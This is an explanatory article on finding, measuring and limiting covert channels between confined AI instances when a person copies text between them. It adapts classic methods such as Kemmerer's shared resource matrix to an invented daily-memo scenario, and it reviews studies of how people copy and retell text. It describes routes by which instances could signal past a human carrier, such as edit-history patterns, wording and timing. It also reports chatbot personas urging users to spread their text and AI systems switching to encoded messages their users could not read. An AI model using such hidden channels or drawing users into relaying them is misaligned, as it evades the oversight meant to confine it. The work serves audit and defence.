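# Covert channels between confined AI systems when people carry the text: how to find, measure and limit them

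## What is a covert channel, and how does a human carrier change it?

A covert channel is a way of passing information in violation of a security policy. In computer security, the term usually concerns two programs on one machine. The policy forbids the first program to send anything to the second, but the first can still pass information by doing something the second can observe, such as filling up a shared disk. Researchers have studied such channels since 1973 and have methods for finding them, estimating how many bits per second they carry, slowing them down and auditing their use.

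The same problem arises with AI systems. A company may run several copies of a language model, a program that reads and writes text. Each running copy is called an instance and has its own conversation and permissions. An instance is confined if it may pass information out only by routes that a stated policy permits. Two confined instances with no network link can still exchange information, because people copy text from one to the other and both use the same logs and documents. The person who copies the text is the carrier. The older methods were developed for operating systems, where the sender was an ordinary program and the link was a file, a disk or a processor. How far they apply to prose and human carriers is an open question.

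### The confinement problem

The literature starts with Lampson's three-page *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), which describes a customer that gives confidential data to a service, a program that belongs to someone else. The service needs the data to do its job, but its owner must not learn them. If the service does the job badly, the customer has the wrong outputs as evidence and can ask for its money back, but if the service leaks the data to its owner, there is generally no sign of it. The confinement problem is how to constrain the service so that it cannot leak.

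Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are crude. The service can remember the data until its owner next calls it, write them to a file in the owner's directory, or send the owner's program a message. More subtly, it can encode data in the bill, because the owner has to receive a copy. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the last two digits of a bill can take any value without looking odd, they can carry a number from 00 to 99, which is between six and seven bits. Lampson thought that a suitably restricted form of bill would cut the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits" and that cutting it to zero would be much harder.

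Two further examples involve nothing that looks like a message. Many systems don't let one program write to a file while another has it open for reading. A service can therefore signal by opening and closing such a file, because the owner's program can try to open the same file and see whether it succeeds. With three files, one for the data and two to synchronize the two programs, the service can send a stream of bits. The service can also vary how heavily it loads the machine, and a program running at the same time can measure the slowdown. That channel is noisy and may be very slow, but a suitable code will get the information through as long as the service has any effect on the machine's speed.

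Lampson sorted these leaks into three classes:

- **Storage** channels use anything the system keeps that the service can write and an unconfined program can read. The file trick belongs here.
- **Legitimate** channels are outputs the service is supposed to produce, such as the bill.
- **Covert** channels are things nobody intended for passing information at all, such as the load on the machine.

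So the bill, the note's best-known example, is not a covert channel by the note's definition. Usage has since widened. Millen remarks in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* that people now call storage and timing channels covert and treat the legitimate class as "information hiding". For AI instances, it is more convenient to define a covert channel even more broadly, as any way of passing information that breaks the policy, including a signal hidden inside permitted text. This definition covers all three classes, and therefore the bill.

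The remedies in the note are stricter than most later practice. A confined program must keep no memory from one call to the next. If it calls no other program, it cannot leak, but it also cannot do much, so Lampson relaxed the rule to allow calls to programs that are either trusted or confined too. Legitimate and covert channels must be masked, meaning that the customer determines what goes into them. The bill can be handled like a purchase order, where the owner publishes prices, the customer works out the bill, and the service can refuse the job. For covert channels, the operating system has to enforce masking by slowing the program down or generating spurious disk activity, which may add a lot of overhead. A customer willing to accept some leakage can reduce that overhead by limiting the channel's capacity instead. Lampson also doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify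 every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

### The American standard and its guide

The US Department of Defense (1985) took a similar, less demanding approach in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, a standard for grading the security of computer systems. Manufacturers could use it to see which security features to build into commercial products, defence agencies could use it to judge how far to trust a system with classified information, and buyers could write its requirements into their specifications. The grades ran from D, for minimal protection, to A, for systems whose design the developers had formally verified.

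Most later work starts from its definitions. A covert channel is any communication channel that a process (a running program) can exploit to transfer information in violation of the system's security policy. In a storage channel, one process writes to a storage location, directly or indirectly, and another reads it. In a timing channel, one process varies its own use of the system's resources to change the response time that a second process observes.

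Millen gives an example of a storage channel from the development of a secure operating system at MITRE, a research organisation. Millen had just proved mathematically that the system obeyed the Bell–LaPadula model, a formal set of rules about who may read and write what. The designer then explained that a highly classified process could signal to a less classified one by using up the disk quota. The proof was sound, but the rules governed only access to data, and they did not treat a full disk as data. Two programs that share one processor can create a timing channel. At agreed moments the sender either runs or stays idle, and the receiver can tell which because it cannot run at the same time.

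Eight years later, the National Computer Security Center published *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) for the vendors who had to meet the criteria and the evaluators who had to check them. The criteria required covert channel analysis at grade B2 and above. The guide divides that work into finding the channels, determining the maximum bandwidth of each, handling them under a defined policy, and producing evidence that this was done. The guide is advisory, and only the criteria counted for compliance. It keeps the criteria's division between storage and timing channels for consistency, but states that in theory there is no fundamental difference between them.

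The guide also excludes channels that only administrators or operators can exploit through privileged software, on the grounds that people in such positions have better ways to leak secrets. That reasoning is reasonable for a disloyal administrator, but it doesn't apply to a loyal employee who unknowingly carries a hidden message, because the programs at either end are then exploiting the channel.

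### Covert relative to what?

The guide collects several older definitions, most of which identify covert channels by their mechanism, such as the use of variables that describe the state of a resource or objects that nobody normally regards as data. It then adopts a definition based on the security policy. A communication between two parties in a real system is covert if and only if the security policy that the system implements forbids communication between them.

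Whether a mechanism is a covert channel therefore depends on the security policy. A signal from a less secret party to a more secret one violates a policy that forbids any flow between them, but is allowed under a policy that lets information pass in that direction. The National Computer Security Center cautions that loosening the policy will not eliminate every covert channel, because programs that share hardware will always affect one another somehow.

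A policy also has to bind the people who apply it. According to the guide, covert channels have no meaning under a discretionary policy, where users decide for themselves who sees their files, because a program acting for the user can then hand the data over openly. Something similar holds when a person copies text between AI instances. If the only rule is that employees copy whatever seems sensible, then anything they copy is permitted and an auditor has nothing to find. The Department of Defense defined a security policy as the laws, rules and practices by which an organisation manages, protects and distributes sensitive information. That definition is broad enough to cover a written rule about what a memo may convey as well as a setting in an operating system.

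### Bits, noise and hidden messages

Noise is whatever makes the received signal differ from the sent one. A channel is noiseless if the receiver decodes every bit correctly with probability 1. The processor-sharing channel is noiseless only while no other programs compete with the two for the processor, because competition makes some bits arrive wrong. The sender can compensate with an error-correcting code, which adds redundant bits that the receiver uses to repair mistakes. This slows the message, because the channel must also carry the redundant bits.

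Bandwidth is the rate at which a channel passes information. Engineers originally measured it in hertz, as a property of analogue signals, and the guide acknowledges that using the term for bits per second is an abuse of terminology, though a common one. For text that moves once a day, bits per message or per day are more convenient units. Capacity is the highest rate at which information can pass without error, and information theory has formulas for it.

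Steganography is hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. In *Stretching the Limits of Steganography*, Anderson distinguishes it from cryptography, which hides a message's meaning but not its existence. The existence of a message is often enough to incriminate someone. Encrypted traffic between a soldier and a hostile government, for example, is damning even if no one can read it. Ordinary office text can also carry hidden information. Anderson repeats a story that Margaret Thatcher, annoyed by leaks from her cabinet, had ministers' word processors encode their identity in the spacing between words, so that a leaked document could be traced to its source.

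### Two instances and an analyst

In this invented example, instance A reads a confidential file about a purchasing project, and instance B writes material for outside partners. No network connects them, but each working day an analyst copies one 600-word memo from A to B. The two instances also share a log and a planning document. Each memo is in English and comes to about 800 tokens, the chunks of text that language models process, which are often whole words and sometimes pieces of words.

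The policy allows B to learn the project's status, but not which of 16 suppliers the company has chosen or a 128-bit cryptographic key that is also in the file. The memo is the permitted channel. If B learns anything about the supplier or the key, by whatever route, the policy has been broken.

If all 16 suppliers are equally likely as far as B can tell, the choice carries 4 bits of information, because four yes-or-no answers cut 16 candidates to 8, 4, 2 and then 1. The 128-bit key is one of about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. A single memo would have to convey one hidden bit per 200 tokens to carry the supplier's identity, and one for roughly every 6 tokens to carry the key. Spreading the key over 20 working days would reduce that to one bit per 125 tokens.

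A leak can also happen without a hidden code. Suppose the memo legitimately reports that a delivery is stuck at a Korean port, and only four of the 16 suppliers ship through Korea. B now has 2 of the 4 bits needed to identify the supplier. If the policy allowed partners to know the supplier, the same sentence would be harmless.

### When the permitted text is the widest route

Analysts in the 1980s mostly assumed that the permitted routes were guarded and looked for small illicit ones beside them, such as a disk quota, a file that won't open or a delayed processor response. In the example, the log and the planning document also offer side routes, and the time a memo becomes ready might serve as a timing signal. But the permitted route is much larger, because the policy allows 800 tokens of free prose across the boundary every day, and prose can say the same thing in many ways.

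A smaller form of this problem appears in earlier work on declassification, the deliberate release of secret material, where an organisation may release more than it means to. C. Kurak and J. McHugh pointed out in 1992 that someone could hide information in a top-secret image and retrieve it once the image had been declassified, a case described in *The image downgrading problem*, on the information hiding homepage. The daily memo is a declassification of this kind, repeated some 250 times a year. Millen distinguishes covert channels, where the two parties are not allowed to communicate at all, from information hiding, where they may communicate but only about certain subjects. The memo puts A and B in the information-hiding position, and the log puts them in the covert-channel position for anything in the confidential file.

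Masking does not work for the memo, because an analyst cannot compute the one correct status report the way a customer can compute a bill from a price list. The analyst could write the memo personally, but would then have no need for instance A. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) considers a customer who can check that a bill is roughly plausible but not that it is exactly right. This customer can no longer guarantee confinement and can only put an upper bound on how much can leak. Schroeder de Witt argues that AI agents routinely put their overseers in this position, since nobody has a complete specification of how a trained model should behave. He also argues that sufficiently capable agents can communicate covertly in ways a passive monitor cannot practically detect, given strong enough assumptions about what the agents share. The argument is theoretical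 and does not establish that any particular pair of models does this, but it does mean that an analyst who finds a memo sensible has learnt little about what else it contains.

The 1985 criteria could treat the analyst as a "subject", since the Department of Defense used that term for a person, process or device that causes information to flow. But the covert channel definitions cover only processes. Steganography offers a closer model. Anderson traces its open study to the prisoners' problem of 1983, in which two prisoners plan an escape through letters that a warden reads. A passive warden reads each letter and stops it or raises the alarm if something looks wrong. An active warden changes the letters to try to destroy any hidden message.

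An analyst can be either of these, or neither. One who pastes the memo across without reading it blocks no more than a cable would. One who reads it first will catch a supplier's name but probably not a pattern in the wording, and unlike the warden has no particular reason to suspect one. Rewriting the memo disrupts the channel most but takes the most work. American postal censors reworded telegrams during the Second World War. Anderson tells of one who changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased". The recipient replied "is father dead or deceased?", which suggests that the original word carried a hidden message.

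## How are covert channels found, and can the method handle people?

Before 1983, most searches for covert channels were ad hoc, and the few systematic tools worked only with a particular specification language. Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology*, published that year, described a search that works on any description of a system, whether in program code, a formal specification or plain English. This makes it the obvious method to try on an office where part of the system is a person who copies a memo.

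### What a channel needs

Kemmerer starts from the minimum conditions for a storage channel:

1. The sender and the receiver have access to the same attribute of a shared resource, such as whether a file is locked.
2. The sender can make that attribute change.
3. The receiver can detect the change.
4. Some mechanism starts the communication and keeps the events in the right order. It can be another, slower channel.

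A timing channel needs the shared attribute and the ordering mechanism too. Both parties must also have a time reference, such as a clock, and the sender must be able to vary how long the receiver takes to detect a change.

The lecture notes for UC Davis' *ECS 235B, Foundations of Computer and Information Security* (2026) count the order of events, as well as a clock, as a time reference. In their example, two virtual machines share a disk, and the receiving machine requests data at positions 139 and 161. If the sending machine has just moved the disk arm to 140, the data from 139 arrive first. If it has moved the arm to 162, the data from 161 arrive first. The order alone conveys one bit. A language model can detect which of two entries comes first, even though it often has no clock.

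### Building the matrix

The shared resource matrix is a table whose columns are operations and whose rows are the attributes of everything that more than one program can read or change. Kemmerer demonstrates it on a toy system with eight operations, in which programs can read, write, open, close, lock and unlock files, and check whether a file is locked or open. A single file needs several rows, because one program may see only that the file is locked while another sees only its size.

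The auditor then goes through the description of each operation and marks every attribute the operation reads (R) or modifies (M). In an English description, words like "if" and "checks" indicate a read, and words like "set" and "replace" indicate a modification. In the toy system, a program that has locked a file can replace the file's contents with those of its own buffer, a temporary store. The column for writing therefore has an R for the lock, the lock holder's identity, the program now running and the buffer, and an M for the file's contents.

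The next step, the transitive closure, adds indirect reads. Suppose a login operation reads the password file and updates a list of active users, and a second operation reads that list. The second operation never opens the password file, but what it reads may depend on that file, so it gets an R in the password row. In general, an operation that reads an attribute also gets an R for everything read by any operation that modifies that attribute. The auditor repeats this until no new marks appear.

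Only a row with both an R and an M can be a storage channel. For each read in such a row, the auditor chooses one of four labels. L means that a legal channel already connects the two parties, so this one doesn't matter. N means that the receiver learns nothing useful, S means that the sender and receiver are the same program, and P means that the channel is a potential covert channel. Of the 28 combinations Kemmerer labelled in the toy system, four were P. They involved only two attributes, the lock and the list of programs that have the file open.

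Finally, the auditor looks for a realistic scenario in which the channel could be used, which Kemmerer says takes imagination and insight into the system. For the list of programs that have a file open, the scenario is close to Lampson's open-file trick. The receiver tries to lock a file and fails if the sender has it open.

Some potential channels have no such scenario. The National Computer Security Center gives an example from Secure Xenix, a Unix-family operating system, where creating a file and starting a new process both alter the table of open files. Creating a file takes up an entry, which another program can notice when it needs an entry itself. Starting a process only raises a counter inside an existing entry, which is no use for signalling.

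### A matrix for the daily memo

A matrix for instances A and B requires a few more details about the example. The memo always covers the same six items. Before sending it on, the analyst checks the edit history of the planning document and drops any item whose entry nobody has changed since the last memo. The analyst usually pastes the rest as it stands, but sometimes summarizes it. Software logs each delivery's time, length and list of items. B can read the memo, the log and the current text of the planning document, but it cannot open the edit history and has no clock.

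The confidential file has no row because only A can open it. To keep the table small, the rows for wording, order, layout and length cover the text of both the memo and the planning document. A full audit would use separate rows for each document. An R in parentheses marks an indirect read that the closure adds.

| Attribute | A writes memo | Analyst copies | Analyst summarises | Software writes log | A edits document | B reads |
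|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | M | R | R, M | (R) | M | R |
| Order | M | R | R, M | (R) | M | R |
| Layout | M | R | R, M | (R) | M | R |
| Length | M | R, M | R, M | R | M | R |
| Time of forwarding | M | M | M | R | | (R) |
| Which items go forward | | M | M | R | | R |
| Edit history | | R | R | (R) | M | (R) |
| Log entries | | | | M | | R |

A has an M for the time of forwarding because the analyst can't forward a memo that A has not finished.

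The closure adds six marks, and the most important is B's indirect read of the edit history. B can see which of the six items arrived, and the analyst reads the edit history to choose them. A changes that history whenever it edits the planning document, so A can affect what B sees by editing one entry and leaving another alone, even though B has no permission to open the history. This route would stay open even if the analyst rewrote every sentence of the memo, because it doesn't depend on the wording.

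B's other new mark is for the time of forwarding, which it can read in the log and use as the time reference that a timing channel requires. The four new marks in the log's column are less interesting. The software doesn't record wording, and the mark for wording is there only because the analyst looks at the text before deciding how much to send.

The labels are harder to apply than in the toy system. Kemmerer's reason for L is that two programs with a legal way to communicate don't need a covert one. In a file system, whether they have a legal way depends on who may write to a file and who may read it. A and B communicate legally every working day, but the policy permits only some topics, so an auditor has to label each row separately for each topic. Otherwise, every row would be labeled L. The wording of the memo, for example, is L for the project's status and P for the supplier.

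The other two labels carry over more easily. If B edits the planning document and then reads its own change, the label is S. The log's record of a memo's length is N, since B can count the words itself. Almost everything else in B's column is P for the supplier and the key. This result is much less selective than four combinations out of 28 because a page of prose gives its writer so much freedom.

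It is easy to construct a scenario in which A uses the edit history to signal to B. Four items, each present or absent, have 16 combinations, enough to identify one of the 16 suppliers. The daily delivery keeps the two instances synchronized, which meets much of the fourth condition. The channel would be noisy because other employees also edit the document and the analyst would forward items that A had not chosen. A would also have to know the analyst's habit, and B would have to know what the pattern meant. We cannot tell from the matrix whether two instances share that knowledge.

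### Flow trees and flow analysis

The matrix shows that the edit history can reach B, but it doesn't list the sequences of operations that would take it there. *Covert flow trees* (Kemmerer and Porras, 1991) introduced a technique that does. The auditor puts the suspected channel at the top of a tree and splits it into two goals, one for something to modify the attribute and one for a receiver to recognise the change. Each goal branches into the operations that can achieve it, or into further goals if the receiver has to infer the change from another attribute.

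The UC Davis notes include an example tree for a file lock. Two operations, locking and unlocking, change the lock. A receiver can detect its state directly, by asking whether the file is locked, or indirectly, by trying to open the file and then asking whether it is open. Combining each operation with each way of detecting it gives four sequences. A tree for the edit history would include the sequence "A edits the document, the analyst copies, B reads" and another in which the analyst summarises instead of copying. An auditor can use each sequence to identify the steps at which someone could observe or interrupt the flow.

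Syntactic information-flow analysis goes through a program or formal specification statement by statement. If a statement copies the value of *b* into *a*, information flows from *b* to *a*. If a program sets *w* to one value when *v* equals some number and to another value otherwise, information also flows from *v* to *w*, although nothing copies *v*. The auditor gives each variable a security level and adopts a rule, for example that information may flow only to a variable of the same or a higher level. The auditor then tries to prove a formula for each flow, usually with a theorem-proving program, and examines by hand any formula that can't be proved.

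This kind of analysis is fairly easy to automate, and it finds every flow that leads to a covert channel in the text it covers. Its weakness is in assigning security levels, because covert channels tend to use internal variables that nobody thinks of as data, and the proper level of such a variable may change with the program using it. If the analysis fixes the level in advance, it reports violations that can't happen when the system runs, because a security check elsewhere in the code prevents them.

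Flow analysis needs a formal specification. The National Computer Security Center considers it unsuitable for specifications in English, so it can't be applied to an analyst's working habits. Noninterference analysis, which tries to prove that nothing one party does changes what another party sees, also needs a formal specification. The shared resource matrix is therefore the easiest of the established methods to extend to an office.

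### How well the searches worked

These methods have found covert channels in real systems, but with many false alarms. The National Computer Security Center reports that flow analysis of Honeywell's SCOMP, a secure computer system, left 68 formulas that the tool could not prove. Fourteen of them corresponded to flows that caused covert channels, and the other 54 were false alarms. In another case, a flow tool reported 117 illegal flows in a twenty-line specification, and all but one were false alarms.

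A method that also considers what the code means can avoid most of this waste, but it takes a lot of skilled work. Applying one by hand to Secure Xenix took two programmer-years. Most of the effort in such a project goes into separating potential channels from harmless flows. Working out which potential channels are real takes less time, because there are typically several orders of magnitude fewer potential channels than harmless flows.

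The matrix has had some success. Kemmerer and colleagues applied it to the design of a secure network front end, a computer that handles communications for a larger one. The fastest channel they found had a worst-case bandwidth of 5,000 bits per second and a typical bandwidth of 20. As a result, the front end was redesigned to block or slow the channels. The developers of the Secure Ada Target, another secure computer, built a matrix by hand and found two covert channels, according to the UC Davis notes.

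Millen recalls that people preferred the matrix to the flow tools because programmers disliked writing formal specifications and could build a matrix from only a summary of the system's commands. He adds that relying on a summary alone was not recommended. A comparison by the National Computer Security Center shows why. For three internal variables of Secure Xenix, it compared a matrix built from the reference manuals with an automated analysis of the source code. The manuals had missed about half of the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another. Even for the operations that the manuals did connect with these variables, more than half of the read and modify marks came from the source code.

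Three variables in one system are a small sample, and better manuals would have given a better matrix. But most offices describe how their employees handle a memo less carefully than reference manuals describe a system.

The matrix method also has a gap with timing channels. Kemmerer used it to find one, in which a program varies how long it keeps the processor. But the guide cautions that the method offers no specific help with timing channels, and UT Austin's *Detecting Covert Channels* says it works only for storage channels. These accounts differ partly over what counts as help. A matrix can record that B is able to read the time of forwarding, but only if the auditor has already thought to give time a row.

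### Why the old methods leave out the operator

The guide leaves out channels that only administrators or operators can exploit, partly because an organisation has to trust these people anyway. The same exclusion still appears in the UC Davis course notes, which include a method for searching source code that starts by ignoring anything that runs on behalf of administrators, since administrators can leak information directly.

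If an auditor applied this rule to the analyst and deleted the two analyst columns from the matrix, no remaining operation would connect the edit history to what B receives. The matrix would no longer show the route, even though nothing in the office had changed. A strict reading of the guide would not require the deletion, because A and B, not the analyst, would be exploiting the channel.

IBM's *Covert channels* contains a rule for trusted software that fits the analyst better. It assumes that trusted software takes no part in covert channel schemes, but it also requires a design that untrusted software cannot use to exploit such channels. Applied to a person, the assumption becomes a judgement about the analyst's loyalty, and the design requirement applies to the analyst's routine. A background check is evidence only of loyalty. An honest analyst who habitually drops unchanged items still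 fails the design requirement.

Older work on separated computers trusts the people who carry data as much as the guide does. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* (Proctor and Neumann, 1992) describes an installation with a separate computer for each level of secrecy and no hardware connecting them. Users may retype data from one computer into another, or operators may move storage media between them. Proctor and Neumann call such systems inherently free of covert channels and write that security fails only when people do not follow proper procedures.

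That conclusion does not extend to the memo. In their installation, people carry data from a less secret computer to a more secret one, which is the direction the policy allows. The analyst carries text the other way, from an instance that has read a confidential file to one that writes for outsiders. The procedure itself also creates the edit-history route, so the route exists even when everyone follows the procedure. In both cases, Proctor and Neumann's warning applies that as manual procedures become more complex, accidental compromise may become frequent and deliberate compromise easy to arrange.

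### What an auditor can use instead of a specification

The closure revealed the edit-history route only because the example states that the analyst checks the edit history. An auditor could not have learned this from the memo or the policy. The guide makes a similar point about software, where the closure adds nothing about internal flows if the auditor knows only the system's outward behaviour.

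The auditor can do without a specification of the two models by assuming that A can alter every feature of the text it writes and that B can detect every feature of the text it receives. The matrix above already makes this assumption. It probably overstates what the models can do, but it means the auditor doesn't have to predict their behaviour. Kemmerer recommends a similar worst-case assumption when a formal specification leaves a result undetermined. Any variable might then affect the result, so the auditor puts an R in every row of the corresponding column.

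Treating the analyst the same way would make the matrix useless. The analyst sees emails, meetings, invoices and the news, any of which might influence what goes into the memo. If each became a row marked R, the closure would show them all reaching B, and the auditor would be like the person with 117 warnings about twenty lines. The entries in the analyst's columns have to be based on evidence of what this person actually does.

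Workflow records can help auditors find covert channels. If the office keeps each memo as A wrote it and as B received it, along with the times and the document's edit history, an auditor can check whether the dropped items match the unchanged entries. *Forensic Leak Detection for Business Process Models* (Accorsi and Wonnemann, 2011) presents a more formal version of this approach. The technique translates a business process into a type of Petri net, a diagram of steps and the conditions for moving between them, and then looks for information leaks. The paper illustrates it with a case from electronic healthcare. The technique works on both the specification of a process and the log files from running it. An office with no reliable written procedure may still have usable logs.

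Logs show only the steps someone recorded, in situations that have already come up. If the analyst holds back the memo whenever a supplier disputes a price, the logs will show nothing until there is a dispute. An interview can bring out such a rule and the reasons for it. However, people may describe the official procedure and leave out habits they no longer notice, so an interview has much the same weakness as a reference manual. Watching the analyst work can reveal steps missing from both the logs and the interview, such as a quick look at the edit history. But an auditor has limited time to watch, and the analyst may be more careful than usual while being watched.

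An auditor could combine these sources by repeating the Secure Xenix comparison, building one matrix from the written procedure and the interviews and another from the records and the observation. Any mark that appears only in the second is something the first missed. Both matrices could miss the same office habit, though, so agreement between them is weaker evidence of completeness than it was for Secure Xenix, where the source code determined what the software did.

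The guide also rejects arbitrary or undocumented search methods that evaluators cannot repeat on test cases they choose. An office audit can meet this standard. For the memo, the auditor notes the evidence for each mark, such as a log entry, an interview answer or an observed action, so that a second auditor can fill in some of the columns independently and compare.

Even a careful audit will be less complete than a search of source code can be. One reason is that the auditor may leave rows out of the matrix, and the closure can't add them. The UC Davis notes call the matrix method comprehensive but incomplete, because it doesn't explain how to identify the shared resources. In Kemmerer's own toy system, the formal specification contained an attribute that was missing from the matrix built from the English description. A paragraph has no agreed list of features comparable to a program's finite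 list of variables, so "wording", which is one row in the table above, could be fifty.

Missing columns are also likely. In SCOMP, a significant amount of code, including code for auditing, debugging and monitoring performance, had no counterpart in the formal specification. People had regarded this code as irrelevant to security, but it could contain variables that served as storage channels. The office equivalents are activities outside the official routine, such as pasting part of a memo into a request for technical support or mentioning a delay to a colleague who also works with B.

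Kemmerer's toy system also runs one process at a time and finishes each operation before starting the next, partly to avoid a "combinatoric disaster". But an analyst may start on a memo, answer the phone and come back to a planning document that A has edited in the meantime. The matrix can include the interruption as another operation, though including every possible interruption would make the table unmanageable.

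The matrix also goes out of date. Kemmerer recommends revising it whenever a change to the system affects what the operations read or modify. With software, the auditor knows to do this when there is a new release. But an analyst's habits can change during a busy week or when a colleague fills in, and people may not think to tell the auditor.

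## What survives when a person carries text from one AI system to another?

In the matrix for the daily memo, an analyst who pastes the text only reads its wording, while one who summarises it also changes the wording. In practice, someone pasting the memo can leave off its last line, and a summary can still include the one fact that B should not have. Researchers have measured some of what people do to text when they pass it on, though mostly with social media posts and short stories. There is also some much less rigorous evidence that people carry text between chatbots.

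### People who post for their chatbots

In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) describes searching hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts on Reddit and a few other websites for people whose chatbots had taken on a persona, meaning a character with a name and a settled way of talking. Lopez searched by hand in case an AI tool sabotaged the results. The pattern hardly appears before January 2025. It became common that April, mostly among users of GPT-4o, one of the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. The personas claimed to have awakened, wrote at length about spirals and consciousness, and encouraged their users to publish this writing. Some accounts ended up posting almost nothing except text written by the AI.

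Much of this text was meant for other AI systems. Users spread "seeds", short prompts intended to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Lopez tried a few on ChatGPT 5 and judged that they worked about half the time. Users also made "spores", longer files that define a specific persona, to restore it in a new conversation or move it to another company's model.

Some users relayed whole conversations. One would copy a persona's comment from Reddit into a chatbot and post the answer, and another would do the same in return, so that two AI systems could talk only through their users. A Reddit user quoted in Lopez's follow-up article, CivAI's *Parasitic AI* (2026), said, "We are being used as copy and paste bots". The relayed messages tend to open and close with elaborate formulas, which Lopez suspects are partly there to show the user which part to copy. In one exchange the AI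 systems switched to encoded text, and Lopez presumes that the people posting it no longer knew what it said.

These conversations show that some people will relay messages between AI systems for months, including messages they cannot read. The conversations were not covert channels, because no policy forbade the users to copy anything.

Lopez also tested how much one such message, made up only of emojis and other symbols, could convey. Lopez asked several models to translate it, telling them only that it was meant for an AI. ChatGPT 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 3.5 all found themes of connection and freedom from constraints. Kimi K2 read it as advice on protecting human imagination while machines help people think, and Claude Sonnet 4 denied that it meant anything. Lopez concluded that the message communicated something but that "the fidelity is rather poor".

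Even that may overstate the result. A broken chain suggests freedom wherever it appears, so the models might have agreed just as well about the same symbols in random order, which Lopez did not test. The test also showed that carriers can lose text by accident. In some early attempts, Lopez forgot to copy the character at the start of the message and the numbers in a list, and had to repeat those attempts.

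The collection of accounts has similar limits. Lopez chose accounts that fitted the pattern and had no comparison group, so the collection can't show how common the behaviour is. Few of the users had published the conversations that led up to their posts. It is also hard to tell how much effect the carried text had, because CivAI reports that GPT-4o takes up the spiral themes without any seed. A chatbot that does so after receiving one might have done it anyway. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from experiments in which AI agents tried to spread ideas to one another with no people involved. Themes of consciousness and persistence were about as common in texts that a model had just drafted for the purpose as in texts that had proved good at spreading.

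One commenter under Lopez's post objected that it left out the users' beliefs and motives. The commenter argued that if users thought they were helping a sentient being in trouble, posting on its behalf was misguided altruism, not the work of a parasite. Lopez replied that users were motivated partly by altruism and partly by a sense of self-importance that the AI had encouraged. Raymond Douglas argues in his essay *Persona Parasitology* that the pattern of text is what spreads, and that the persona is only a symptom of it. On this view, a persona could be sincerely friendly while the text that produces it spreads aggressively. A commenter on that essay preferred a simpler explanation, in which vaguely spiritual text keeps some users talking and a model trained for engagement learns to produce it.

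Douglas predicted that different routes of transmission would produce distinct variants, and wrote that if the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026, this would be evidence against selection shaping it. By March 2026, about half of the accounts Lopez was tracking had stopped posting such material. Lopez dates the start of this decline to August 2025, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o for a few days.

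An auditor doesn't need to settle most of this argument, because the matrix depends on what A can change and B can detect, whatever A intends. The carrier's motives matter more. Lopez's users often thought of the AI as a friend or partner, but an analyst who moves a memo every afternoon probably doesn't. The Reddit posts also don't show how often office workers copy text from one AI tool to another.

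### Copying and pasting

The best measurements of how people copy text are older than chatbots. In *Information Evolution in Social Networks*, Adamic, Lento and colleagues (2014) followed thousands of texts that Facebook users copied more than 460 million times between April 2009 and October 2011. Facebook had no button for sharing a post at the time, so people selected a friend's text, pasted it into their own post and sometimes edited it before publishing.

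People introduced a change in 11% of the copies of one widely copied text about health care, and the rest were exact. The few texts that changed in more than half of their copies told people to add something, such as their children's birthweights. If the analyst altered memos at that 11% rate, about two of the 20 memos in a working month would reach B changed.

The figure for exact copies may be too high for an auditor's purposes. Before grouping the texts, Adamic and colleagues removed punctuation and capital letters, so two posts they counted as identical could have differed in both. The data therefore cannot show whether a signal in the punctuation or spacing would have survived.

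Changes are more common at the ends of a text than in the middle. Adamic and colleagues took the most common version of each text, split it into sequences of four words, and looked for each sequence in the other versions. On average, a sequence from the middle appeared in 70.2% of them, the first four words in 59.3% and the last four in 50.3%. Each version counts once, however many people copied it, so these percentages are much lower than the share of exact copies. People miss the first or last words when they drag a mouse across a text, which is the same sort of slip as Lopez's missing first character. They also add remarks at one end, and some copied the words on Facebook's buttons along with the text.

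When an analyst pastes a memo from one AI system, A, into another, the body usually arrives as A wrote it, including features the analyst would never notice. Whether the layout survives depends on the software, because a plain text box drops bold type and may flatten a table.

*The Effects of Evolutionary Adaptations on Spreading Processes in Complex Networks* (2018) notes that the "Share" button has since replaced this kind of copying on social networks. No such button connects A and B, so the analyst still copies text manually, as Facebook users did in 2009.

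### Retyping and light editing

Adamic and colleagues found so many typing errors in some versions that people must have retyped them character by character. A typist copies the words but may not reproduce the exact characters. Retyping removes double spaces, which the typist does not see or takes for mistakes, and adds new errors. Word choice and order should mostly survive, since the typist has the text in view. But retyping the 600-word memo at 40 words a minute would take 15 minutes, so an analyst is unlikely to do it unless they cannot paste between the two computers.

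When people reproduce a sentence imperfectly, their mistakes follow a pattern. *Evaluating Models of Robust Word Recognition with Serial Reproduction* (2021) passed sentences from person to person and describes the process as gradually editing them towards what people expect others to say. An odd word is therefore more likely to change than an ordinary one. The study concerns how people recognise words in context, and a typist copying from a printed page should make fewer such substitutions.

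Light editing leaves most of a text unchanged. In the health care text, one person put "thinks that" at the front, and about 60,000 people copied that version. Others changed "the rest of the day" to "the next 24 hours", and later copies kept the change. The text around these edits stayed the same. If an analyst corrects a date and shortens the greeting in the memo, nearly all of its 800 tokens still reach B unaltered.

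An analyst who edits a memo may change as little as the wartime censor who reworded a telegram, but the censor changed a word that looked suspicious. The analyst changes whatever reads badly, so a hidden signal may survive if the memo reads well.

### Summarising from memory

Retelling damages wording far more. In *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story*, Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues (2024) passed each of 116 short stories along a chain of three people. Each person read the story for at least 40 seconds, then retold it in their own words on a new page. The researchers counted the concepts in each version, treating synonyms as one concept where the context allowed. At every step, 55–60% of the concepts in the new version were not in the previous one. Words learned early in childhood survived better than words learned later.

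Meaning can also shift. In one of the stories, a lonely old man bores his neighbours with politics while his wife is away looking after a grandchild. By the third retelling, the man and his wife fight about politics, and she prefers to spend her time with the grandson.

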